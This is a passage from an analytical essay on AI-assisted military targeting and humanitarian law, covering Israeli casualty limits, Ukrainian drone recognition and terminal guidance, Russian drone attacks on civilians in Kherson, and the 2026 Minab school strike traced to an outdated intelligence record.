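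The IDF says its estimates take account of all reasonably available information, and it told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm. Comparing the estimates with the number of people who died would test this claim, but no such comparison is public.

### Casualty limits by rank

Once a file contains an expected number of civilian deaths, a commander can compare that number with a limit, which armed forces call a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that a strike expected to kill fewer civilians than the limit may go ahead without higher-level approval. The United States and some of its allies have also used such limits.

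Accounts agree that after 7 October 2023 Israel raised its limits on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, but they differ on the numbers. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that mid-level Israeli officers could order attacks that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Country News, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger.

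| Target and period | Reported limit or approval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Senior militant, 2014 | 1 civilian | Mimran, in The Washington Post |
| Senior official, earlier operations | Dozens killed | A source in +972 Magazine |
| Low-level Hamas member, war from October 2023 | About 15 civilians | The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, in The Washington Post |
| Low-level targets, from November 2023 | Half the earlier limit | Country News |
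| A few strikes approved by the high command | Up to 100 at risk | Country News |
| One top Hamas commander, war from October 2023 | Hundreds killed | Sources in +972 Magazine |

The first two rows conflict, so the size of the later increase is uncertain. The units also differ. If 20 people are "at risk" and each has a 40 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is eight, not 20.

According to The Forward, the army told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently followed the law, and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. The IDF's published procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and do not permit attacks on a whole category of targets. A limit on civilian deaths that depends on rank can fit that rule if officers still weigh each case below the limit. But one +972 source said that when the directive was "Collateral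 Damage 5", officers could act on every file with a prediction of five or fewer civilian deaths, so by his account the limit had replaced the separate assessment.

### Doubt about the target changes the calculation

Such limits usually assume that the target himself is lawful. Let *p* be the probability that he is, and let *N* be the number of bystanders expected to die. If he turns out to be a civilian, his own death is civilian harm too, so the expected number of civilian deaths is *N* + (1 − *p*). The attack gains its military advantage only if he is a lawful target, so the expected advantage is *p* times what his death would otherwise be worth. Expected civilian deaths per unit of advantage are therefore

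(*N* + 1 − *p*) / *p*.

If the target has a probability *p* = 0.8 of being lawful and the attack would kill *N* = 5 bystanders, the expected number of civilian deaths is 5.2 and the expected military advantage is 0.8 of its full value. That is 6.5 civilian deaths per unit of advantage, compared with 5 in a file that treats the target's status as certain. In 100 such attacks, 500 bystanders and 20 wrongly identified men would die, along with 80 lawful targets.

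| Probability that the target is lawful | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per unit of advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 11.0 |

The figure rises from 5 to 6.5 mostly because the advantage is smaller. The target's own possible death adds only 0.25. Doubt about where the target is has a similar effect. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that he is out, and the bystanders are in the house either way, the figure rises to about 7.2.

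The status of people near the target can also be uncertain. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that harm to combatants, and to civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, does not count as incidental civilian harm. If a strike will kill six people besides the target and an aid labels two of them as fighters, the file may list four civilian deaths. But if each of those two labels is only 80 per cent likely to be right, the expected number is 4.4.

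The Protocol doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but discounting the advantage for doubt about the target's status fits its wording better than treating the target as certainly lawful. It compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, and both words allow for probability. A lawyer could argue that once the attacker reasonably believes the target is lawful, the proportionality assessment may take that as settled. But if the required certainty were 0.8, a rise from 0.79 to 0.81 would then turn a protected target into a certain gain.

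A count of deaths also omits damage to property, which the proportionality rule covers. One of +972's sources said that staff planning attacks on power targets in earlier wars assumed everyone would leave, so they always put the expected number of civilian deaths at zero. Even if the evacuation succeeded and that estimate was correct, the residents would still have lost their homes.

### Why a good average cannot replace distinction

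If a man alone in a field has a 30 per cent chance of being a lawful target and nobody else is in danger, the formula gives 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 civilian deaths per unit of advantage. That ratio is much better than the 6.5 in the earlier case, even though the man is probably a civilian. With a 10 per cent chance, the ratio is 9, still below a limit of 20.

The ratio has the same flaw as the simple decision rule because, in both, a large enough gain can outweigh the possible death of a protected person. The law allows that weighing only for incidental harm, so an attack must first satisfy the principle of distinction.

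For the same reason, 99 carefully verified attacks cannot make up for an attack on a house that nobody checked. Averaging the strikes would also conflict with the IDF's own requirement to assess each strike separately.

### Experts disagree about what is excessive

Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls the essence of the proportionality rule "uncontroversial". An experiment by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, showed that applying the rule is controversial. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The researchers gave them two wartime scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

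The experts' answers varied with the factors that the law makes relevant, but did not converge to a reasonable degree. Agreement also differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones, but that result predates the war in Gaza by several years, so it is little evidence of the limits the army set in October 2023. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could help it find a coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths, "but they couldn't".

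A survey that asks officers for the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths may exaggerate how much they would disagree in practice. A commander has to judge whether the harm from a particular attack is excessive, which is easier than naming a maximum. Two officers whose limits for killing one junior fighter are three and 15 civilian deaths would both reject an attack expected to kill 100. They would disagree about an attack expected to kill five, and many of the reported strikes on homes fell between those limits.

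*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, offers a more usable approach, which is to focus on the steps an armed force takes before an attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards.

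### Whether numbers discipline the judgment or displace it

One argument for using numbers is that unaided judgment is unreliable. Quist, in *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, quotes a warning by Cohen and the psychologist Paul Slovic that gut instinct and emotion can take the place of deliberation in these decisions. To write down an estimate, somebody has to ask who is in the building, and investigators can later compare the estimate with the number of dead. A numerical limit also lets a commander restrain many units at once. An instruction to "take more care" might have had no effect, but if the report about November 2023 is right, halving the limit for low-level targets ruled out a whole class of attacks.

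Dorsey, drawing on work by Taylor Kate Woodcock, argues that numbers can replace the judgment they are meant to inform. A commander may anchor on an early estimate of five deaths and, after seeing children enter the building, raise it only to seven when the evidence supports 15. Commanders who routinely follow an aid's figures may lose practice in judging for themselves. A fixed limit on civilian deaths can also stop them from asking whether a particular target is worth any. These risks are plausible, but Dorsey's paper does not measure how often they occur. Experiments on how people respond to stated uncertainty provide more direct evidence.

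The reports from Gaza support part of each argument. The officer who could act on every file at or below "Collateral Damage 5" described a number taking the place of judgment. Yet if Mimran is right that the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant, a numerical rule can also be strict. Commanders raised the limit after 7 October, but a purely verbal standard could have become just as permissive. The phone formula measured the wrong thing, and did so badly, which is a reason to demand better estimates rather than an argument against estimating.

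Dorsey's objection is strongest against an aid that declares an attack proportionate. To learn to make that judgment from examples, a model would need past attacks correctly labelled as excessive or not, but the experts in the experiment could not agree on such labels. The model would instead learn the preferences of whoever labelled the data.

The number of people in a building, by contrast, has a true value that better observation can approach. An aid can reasonably estimate this number if it shows the range, the source and the time of the last check. An officer can then be required to obtain higher approval above a set limit. Below that limit, the officer should still have to record why this target justifies the expected deaths, even when the expected number is one.

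## Ukraine: recognising military equipment, surrender and protected vehicles

Software in Ukraine mostly searches for the tanks, guns and soldiers of a regular army, whereas in Gaza the Israeli military had to pick out fighters and military sites among a civilian population. Correctly identifying a target therefore settles more of the legal question in Ukraine. But a target's status can change within seconds, for instance when a soldier puts his hands up, and some Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack after the pilot can no longer stop it.

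### What Delta and Avengers display

Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield platform, has a live map of enemy and friendly positions that soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State. Some entries come from other software, such as Griselda, which extracts locations from intercepted Russian conversations and from chat messages. Drone operators can then fly to the location to see what is there, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Officers in Gaza said they skipped this kind of separate check for junior operatives.

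Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found it unclear how often Ukrainian forces used Delta and with what results. The Ministry of Defence has since reported, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), that troops add more than 8 million objects to the map every month. They logged 200,218 confirmed hits by drones in June 2026, almost twice January's total. Units earn rewards for confirmed hits. The ministry divides the hits into personnel, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones, but gives no figure for attacks that crews called off or for targets that turned out to be protected.

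Avengers is the tool within Delta that searches video for enemy forces. In September 2024, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko* reported that it was detecting 12,000 enemy vehicles and pieces of equipment a week. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reported that the training data had reached 5 million labelled frames by August 2026, covering tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Avengers processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. Delta carries more than 75,000 a day, so if the ministry counts streams the same way for both, Avengers examines about one in 20.

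The best-known accuracy figure is 70 per cent, but sources define it differently. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives it as the accuracy for "unique units", with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The ministry's 2026 release gives it as the share of all enemy targets that Avengers detects. A tool that finds most targets can still raise many false alarms. The rate of false detections matters more to a civilian driver, but the ministry has not published one. CSIS reports a rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound.

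### Why an object class is better evidence here

Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets because of their membership, even when they are asleep. Uniforms make that membership visible, so the attacker does not have to infer it, as Lavender's users did for members of an irregular group. For uniformed soldiers, as for tanks and howitzers, the attacker mainly has to rule out a short list of exceptions.

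| Label, assuming it is correct | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, howitzer or air defence system | A military object by nature | Whose it is, and whether it is already a wreck |
| Uniformed soldier | Usually a combatant | Whether he is a medic, is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight |
| Shahed drone | An attacking weapon with nobody aboard | Where the debris will fall |
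| Truck | Very little, unless it is a military model | Who is using it, and for what |
| Car or minivan | Almost nothing | Who is using it, and for what |

The consequences of a mistake vary too. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which CSIS describes as a serious problem for recognition software. Attacking an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a drone, but attacking a family's van mistaken for a military truck may kill the family. A single accuracy figure could count both errors equally.

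### Attacks that continue after the link is lost

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone usually crashes. Terminal guidance software avoids this by steering the last part of the flight. C. J. Chivers (2025), in The New York Times Magazine, describes a test of one such product, Underdog. The pilot put a cursor over a moving car and selected "pixel lock", and the drone dived at the car by itself until he took back control at the last moment. He later turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the software would have let him lock on to that too. The software tracks an object in the image but has no information about its legal status.

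CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Its range has also grown. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, describes a module by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) describes a drone with the same company's technology that can lock on to a target from 1,000 metres, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Chivers reports that Underdog had reached 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025.

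A longer range leaves more time for the target's status to change. Chivers puts the top speed of small multicopters at 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. At that speed, a drone covers 400 metres in 13 seconds, 1,000 in 32 and 2,000 in 64. The pilot can still turn the drone away, but only while the link holds. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack, whereas a manually flown one would probably have crashed.

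In one strike that Chivers recounts, a Ukrainian crew locked a drone on to a building in the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had detected signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. The attacking drone lost its signal during the dive and hit an outside wall, while another drone streamed the result. A better display would not have helped the crew protect civilians once they had lost control. If civilians had come out of the door during the dive, the crew might have seen them on the other drone's video without being able to stop the attacking drone.

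An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and the law does not prohibit artillery for that reason. The comparison works well for a tank on an open road. It is weaker for a man on foot, because a drone pilot with a good link can often keep control for longer and lock on later. Waiting is a military disadvantage where jamming is heavy. An aid could at least show the pilot the expected time to impact and how likely the link is to last until then.

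A lock can also shift from the target to another object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away and hit a pile of debris. It could equally have hit a parked car. Chivers notes that the Underdog test involved a lone vehicle, with no traffic or parked cars that the software could confuse with it.

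The ministry's 2026 release describes another common use of models trained on Avengers data, in which an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The release does not specify whether a person approves each target. In 2025 CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack. But the founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told Chivers that its quadcopters could attack soldiers with or without a person involved, and Chivers could not establish whether any had done so without one. A drone that attacks without a person involved is an autonomous weapon, and no one can notice an exception that the class list omits.

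### Surrender

A soldier who surrenders is out of combat and therefore protected, but in Ukraine he may have only a drone to surrender to. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, "only drones", until he gave himself up.

Video is good evidence of surrender because it can show raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth, but it is less good at showing intention. A man may throw up his arms to shield himself, or keep his hands up only until the drone leaves. If drones automatically turned away from raised hands, some soldiers would exploit it. That is a reason to keep watching the man, which takes relatively few resources when, as CSIS reports, a strike often takes one or two drones where it once took eight or nine.

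The class lists that the ministry and CSIS publish do not include surrendering soldiers. A model trained to find infantry would probably still label a soldier "infantry" after he surrendered, and that label would be correct. The model might even give him a higher confidence score because he would be standing still in the open.

If a soldier raises his hands when the drone is 300 metres away, the pilot has about ten seconds to react. The pilot must turn the drone away if the link still works, but if it has failed, the drone may kill a protected man even though the decision to attack was lawful when the pilot made it. The pilot would be harder to excuse if the soldier had already dropped his rifle before the pilot locked the drone onto him, because the pilot could then have foreseen the surrender.

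### Wounds

A wounded soldier is protected only if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself, which is often hard to tell from an image. A soldier lying motionless may be unconscious, dead, asleep or hiding, and the law allows an attack on him if he is only asleep or hiding. A soldier who is crawling may be trying to reach help or a weapon. Some of the doubt is about how to interpret the law, because lawyers could disagree about whether a wounded man crawling towards his own lines is trying to escape, which would end his protection.

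A person's legal status often changes because of the attack itself. The New York Times' *Russia Attacking Ukrainian Medics with Drones* describes a soldier, Aleksandr, whom a Russian drone wounded between the lines, on ground that both sides watch almost constantly. His status might have changed by the time any later drone reached him. In an attack that Chivers describes, Ukrainian crews sent four drones against a howitzer under a log roof, at intervals of two minutes or less. The gun remained a lawful target throughout, but its crew could have been out of combat after the first explosion. An aid could mark anyone near a recent strike as "condition unknown" and prompt the next pilot to look before locking on. The prompt would not help if someone collapsed after the drone had locked on and the link had failed.

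### Medical vehicles

The red cross makes an ambulance's special protection visible but does not create it, so an attacker who knows that an unmarked van is an ambulance must still spare it unless someone is using it to harm the enemy. A camera can show a red cross or a stretcher going in, but not ammunition hidden under the stretcher. The possibility of hidden ammunition does not remove the protection.

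According to CSIS, ZIR, a targeting kit for drones, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Neither this list nor the ministry's includes ambulances, so an ordinary ambulance would probably appear as a minivan or truck, and an armoured one as an armoured vehicle. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a guidance mode tuned for armoured targets. Limiting a drone to such targets should protect civilian cars, but not the crew of an armoured ambulance. A "possible ambulance" warning would miss some unmarked ambulances, but a false warning would usually require only a second look.

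Status can also change during a journey. A truck may carry shells to the front and wounded soldiers back, and it looks the same from above in both directions. The wounded are protected whatever the status of the truck. If soldiers load a casualty into a vehicle after a pilot has locked on to it, the drone will still follow it. Drones raise the same problem. Chivers reports that some Ukrainian units use the Bumblebee, an attack drone, to deliver blood to medics in bunkers.

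### Civilian cars near the front

A car becomes a military objective through its use, such as carrying soldiers or ammunition. Armies use ordinary-looking vehicles, and Trench Art (2026) shows a Ukrainian drone about to hit a Russian van in a campaign against supply lines. An image may show uniformed men getting in, but will rarely show what is in the boot. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans among the "target types" ZIR can identify, but doesn't explain whether crews use those labels to choose such vehicles as targets or to exclude them.

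A vehicle's location can matter more than its image in judging whether it is military. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 4 per cent of civilian ones. On a supply road, 950 of 1,000 vehicles are military. The model flags 855 of them and two civilian vehicles, so more than 99 per cent of its flags are right. In a town where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 18 of those and 39 civilian ones, so only 32 per cent of its flags are right. A pilot who learned to trust the model on the supply road would be badly misled in the town.

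The pilot may also see too late that a car is civilian. If children get out after the drone has locked on, the pilot has to turn the drone away, which is impossible once the link is lost. Where civilians still drive, waiting to lock on until someone has identified the occupants is therefore more important than being able to lock on from farther away.

### Captured and abandoned equipment

A tank whose crew has fled usually remains a lawful target, because the enemy could recover it. Destroying a burnt-out wreck may offer no military advantage. If the attacker's own side has captured the tank, hitting it is a serious mistake but not an attack on a civilian object. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a tank's model often does not show whose it is.

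Images can show open hatches or fire damage, but they show less reliably whether a tank can be repaired. Delta has an advantage here because it stores friendly positions and the results of earlier attacks, with 820,000 reports in the past year. If the map linked those reports to individual vehicles and showed the date of each report, a pilot could see that another crew had already destroyed a tank. A change after the lock matters less than in the other cases, since a tank does not become civilian when its crew jumps out. The main new danger would be to bystanders, such as villagers who come to strip the wreck for parts.

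### Kherson: when the operator has no doubt

Showing uncertainty better helps only an attacker who wants to spare protected people. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone pilots had systematically attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson since July 2024. The Commission interviewed 91 people and established where 124 published videos were filmed. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the pilots steered by live video. They chased people on foot and on bicycles, and sometimes waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. In October 2024 a drone hit an ambulance that had come for a wounded woman in the village of Veletenske. A second ambulance arrived, and another drone set it on fire with the driver inside.

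The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), published in October, extended the Commission's findings to an area more than 300 kilometres long, where local authorities had counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured. The Commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. A year later, it made further findings about attacks on the power system, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026).

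Video cannot prove that a man in ordinary clothes is not a soldier, but if the pilots were in doubt, they had to presume he was a civilian. The Commission found no sign of military personnel or equipment at the places it investigated. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published the videos with threats and mockery, and announced that "any transport in the red zone" was a legitimate target. A score of 0.99 for "civilian" would have added nothing to what these pilots could already see.

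The channels chose which videos to publish, so the videos cannot be used to estimate what share of all Russian drone strikes hit civilians. The Commission could not complete its investigation of Russian allegations against Ukrainian drone units because it had no access to the occupied areas, feared for witnesses' safety and received no answers from Russia. These limits do not weaken its finding about the attacks it documented.

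The Commission relied on the live cameras to show that the pilots knew whom they were attacking. The rule "any transport in the red zone" specifies an object class and an area, which is roughly what a drone needs to search for targets by itself. Someone could load the same rule into such a drone and kill the same people without any pilot seeing them. Investigators would then need a record of who chose the class, who drew the area and what they knew about the people living there.

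## The Minab school strike: a status ten years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Unlike the Russian pilots in Kherson, who could see that they were attacking civilians, the Americans who planned the Minab strike apparently thought they were attacking a naval building. The school building had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, until about ten years earlier. The US military's intelligence records still classified it as part of the base.

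The doubt in this case was about whether the site's recorded status was still current. A recent look at the site would have settled it, without a sharper image or a ruling on a difficult point of law. Press reports since the strike suggest that the American military could have known the record was out of date, because an analyst had written down the change and the targeting software included warnings about old records.

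### The strike and the count of the dead

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. The public evidence doesn't show whether somebody reviewed the result of the first strike before releasing the other missiles or the crew had programmed all three together. A review would have given them a chance to stop, but if all three were programmed together, only a check before launch could have helped.

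Counts of the dead differ, even those from Iranian state media. *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, gives a total of 168 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report of July 2026, cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Since 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in the other, someone may have confused the two.

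A UN fact-finding mission counted fewer deaths, reported as at least 156 civilians in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) and as 157 in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), gives a combined toll of at least 178 for Minab and a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. Opinio Juris reports at least 22 deaths in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for the school. In March, American news organisations had reported at least 165 deaths (OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026)) and at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)). By any of these counts, this was one of the deadliest American strikes on civilians in decades.

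### How a naval building became a school

Just Security recounts that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school also had a website or similar online presence for years. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017.

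The site changed again in 2022, when new walls separated what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it. An analyst who had corrected the school's entry in 2019 and never looked again would have missed the clinic, which has special protection as a medical unit. The rest of the compound was still a naval base and a lawful target, so the United States had to distinguish what it could attack from what it could not by a few walls that had changed twice in ten years.

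Ten days after the strike, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Such a general claim is not information about this school, and nobody has published evidence that would overcome the presumption that the school was in civilian use.

The UN mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com. Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. The phrase means that the attackers aimed at that building, whether or not they knew it was a school.

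### The database behind the target

The classification came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects intelligence on foreign armed forces for the Pentagon. For decades the agency has kept its basic records in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. Each site's entry has an identifying number, coordinates and a code for the type of facility, such as a naval base or a fuel depot. Planners at the regional commands use these entries to build target lists.

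The facility code "naval facility" records that somebody judged the site to be a naval facility at its last review. Once a planner copies the code into a target folder without the review date, it appears to describe the site's present status, which is what matters legally. Just Security reports that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's coding without checking it against current imagery. A military lawyer who then reviewed the folder would have seen a building coded as naval and would have had no reason to object.

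MIDB dates from the 1990s and depends heavily on analysts who enter changes by hand. In the late 2010s the DIA began to build a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which has run behind schedule. MARS is meant to take in far more information, use software to detect changes, and connect records that used to be in separate systems. It might have helped at Minab if it had connected the school's entry to newer images or to other analysts' work, but filling it with old codes would have reproduced the error.

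The military had long known about this risk. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three Chinese citizens. The embassy had moved there three years earlier, but US databases still listed it at the old address. TRT World reports that the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work that had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin". The databases failed to show a protected building in Belgrade, while in Minab they still showed a military one that no longer existed.

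### A note and a set of warnings

At least one American analyst noticed the school and flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. But the analyst made the note in a tool that had no link to the target database, and the people who prepared the strike almost seven years later never saw it.

CNN's account concerns a different source of doubt, the age of the intelligence. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds, from the same CNN reporting, that the alerts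 were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for analysts to re-verify old intelligence.

Both stories rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm either, but they are compatible. If both are correct, the commanders saw and overrode a general warning that the record was old, while the specific information that the building had changed remained in a system they did not use. The warning therefore gave them much less reason to doubt the record than the information their own organisation already held would have.

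### What an old record is worth

A simple model shows how age weakens a classification. Let *h* be the share of listed military sites that stop being military in a typical year, and suppose this rate is constant. The probability that an entry is still right *t* years after the last check is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If *h* is 2 per cent, an entry that was correct ten years ago has a probability of 0.98^10, or about 0.82, of still being correct. The table gives the expected number of wrong entries in a list of 1,000.

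| Years since the last check | If 1% change each year | If 2% change | If 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 49 | 96 | 226 |
| 10 | 96 | 183 | 401 |

These rates are invented, and the true rate surely varies by type of site. A missile silo seldom becomes anything else, but a plain building on the edge of a base can easily become a school if the town beside it needs classrooms. The DIA could estimate the rates by rechecking a random sample of old entries and counting how many sites had changed. Testing the database's calibration in this way matters at least as much as testing the software that reads it.

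The age of a record is a strong reason to check a building again, even though age alone is weak evidence that the building has changed. The 0.82 probability that the building is still naval corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1. One commercial satellite image would have been enough to show the street entrances, painted sports field and brightly coloured walls. If these features together are 50 times as likely at a building that has left the base as at one the navy still uses, seeing them lowers the odds to 4.5/50, or 0.09 to 1, and the probability that the building is naval to about 8 per cent.

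The commanders did not take a fresh look at the targets because it would take time. If the opening list contained 1,000 targets and each look took half an hour, 50 analysts could have reviewed them all in ten hours. Ten analysts could have reviewed the 200 oldest entries in the same time. An army under surprise attack might not have ten hours, but the United States and Israel chose when this war began, and a building can't move. Just Security similarly argues that the legal duty to do everything "feasible" depends on circumstances, but that using data years out of date is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is fixed and unclassified images show the change.

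Feasibility also depends on rank. An analysis in Lawfare quotes commentators who observe that a very senior commander may be able to take measures well beyond a junior commander's authority, so the duty to obtain information can extend to the top of the chain of command. It adds that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France, among others, read the law as requiring accurate intelligence about protected objects before an attack. A captain preparing target folders probably could not have postponed the opening strikes by a day, but the senior commanders in CNN's account are more likely to have had that power.

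### What the Maven Smart System did

Project Maven started with computer vision for drone video, but the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir Technologies builds, is much broader. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a company conference in March. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, suggesting approaches and munitions.

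Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder credits Claude, as part of Maven, with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, when the school was struck. This doesn't show that Claude suggested the school, and no published record shows whether the model handled the school's entry. If it did, much would depend on which fields Maven supplied. A language model given the words "IRGC naval facility" and a pair of coordinates can write a fluent summary of a naval target, but it can't mention a review date or an analyst's note it hasn't received. The fluency may also make the summary look better supported than the entry it came from.

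Accounts of Maven's part in the strike have changed over the year. In March, officials said AI was an unlikely cause, though investigators were still examining it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. In September, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. That same month, the Indian newspaper Jagran wrote in *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026) that the investigation had blamed both old information and excessive reliance on AI.

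These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The DIA's wrong code existed before Maven was involved, so Maven did not create the error. But Maven could have recommended a target based on that code, and officers could have trusted the recommendation more than they would have trusted a ten-year-old database entry. Just Security warned in March that such a tool might have given the old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence".

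At least three different things could have happened, and each would need a different fix. Maven may only have displayed the DIA's entry on a map, in which case the entry was at fault. It may have ranked the school highly because the school was listed as a fixed, well-located naval building close to other targets, without lowering the rank to account for the age of the evidence. Or it may have imported the entry without the alert attached to it, which would be the worst software design failure of the three because Maven would have removed a doubt recorded in its source. Public information doesn't show which of these happened.

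David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human would make the final decision in almost any strike prepared with a decision aid. His statement leaves open what that person knew, how many other targets were waiting, and whether anyone was assigned to question the recommendation.

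Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using more AI is sensible if the new tools compare old entries with recent images and public maps, because a program can check every site on a list while analysts examine the mismatches. It would be much less useful if the program checked one database against another that had copied the same code, since that would count a single observation twice.

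### An inquiry without a public result

Cohen describes the Pentagon's usual "battle damage assessment" as a review in three phases. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, the DIA normally examines all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered the third phase, and Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official told CNN that a formal inquiry by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace it.

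That general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's sources said Central Command had instead "locked down" the interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read them. If so, officers still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from the interviews. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American error might have caused it, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

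The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes reported Petraeus's remarks. Bereaved families and survivors testified in Tehran at the end of November, at the first hearing of a civil case, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026). The court may establish who died and what they suffered, but it cannot obtain the American target folder.

### Whether a data error can be a war crime

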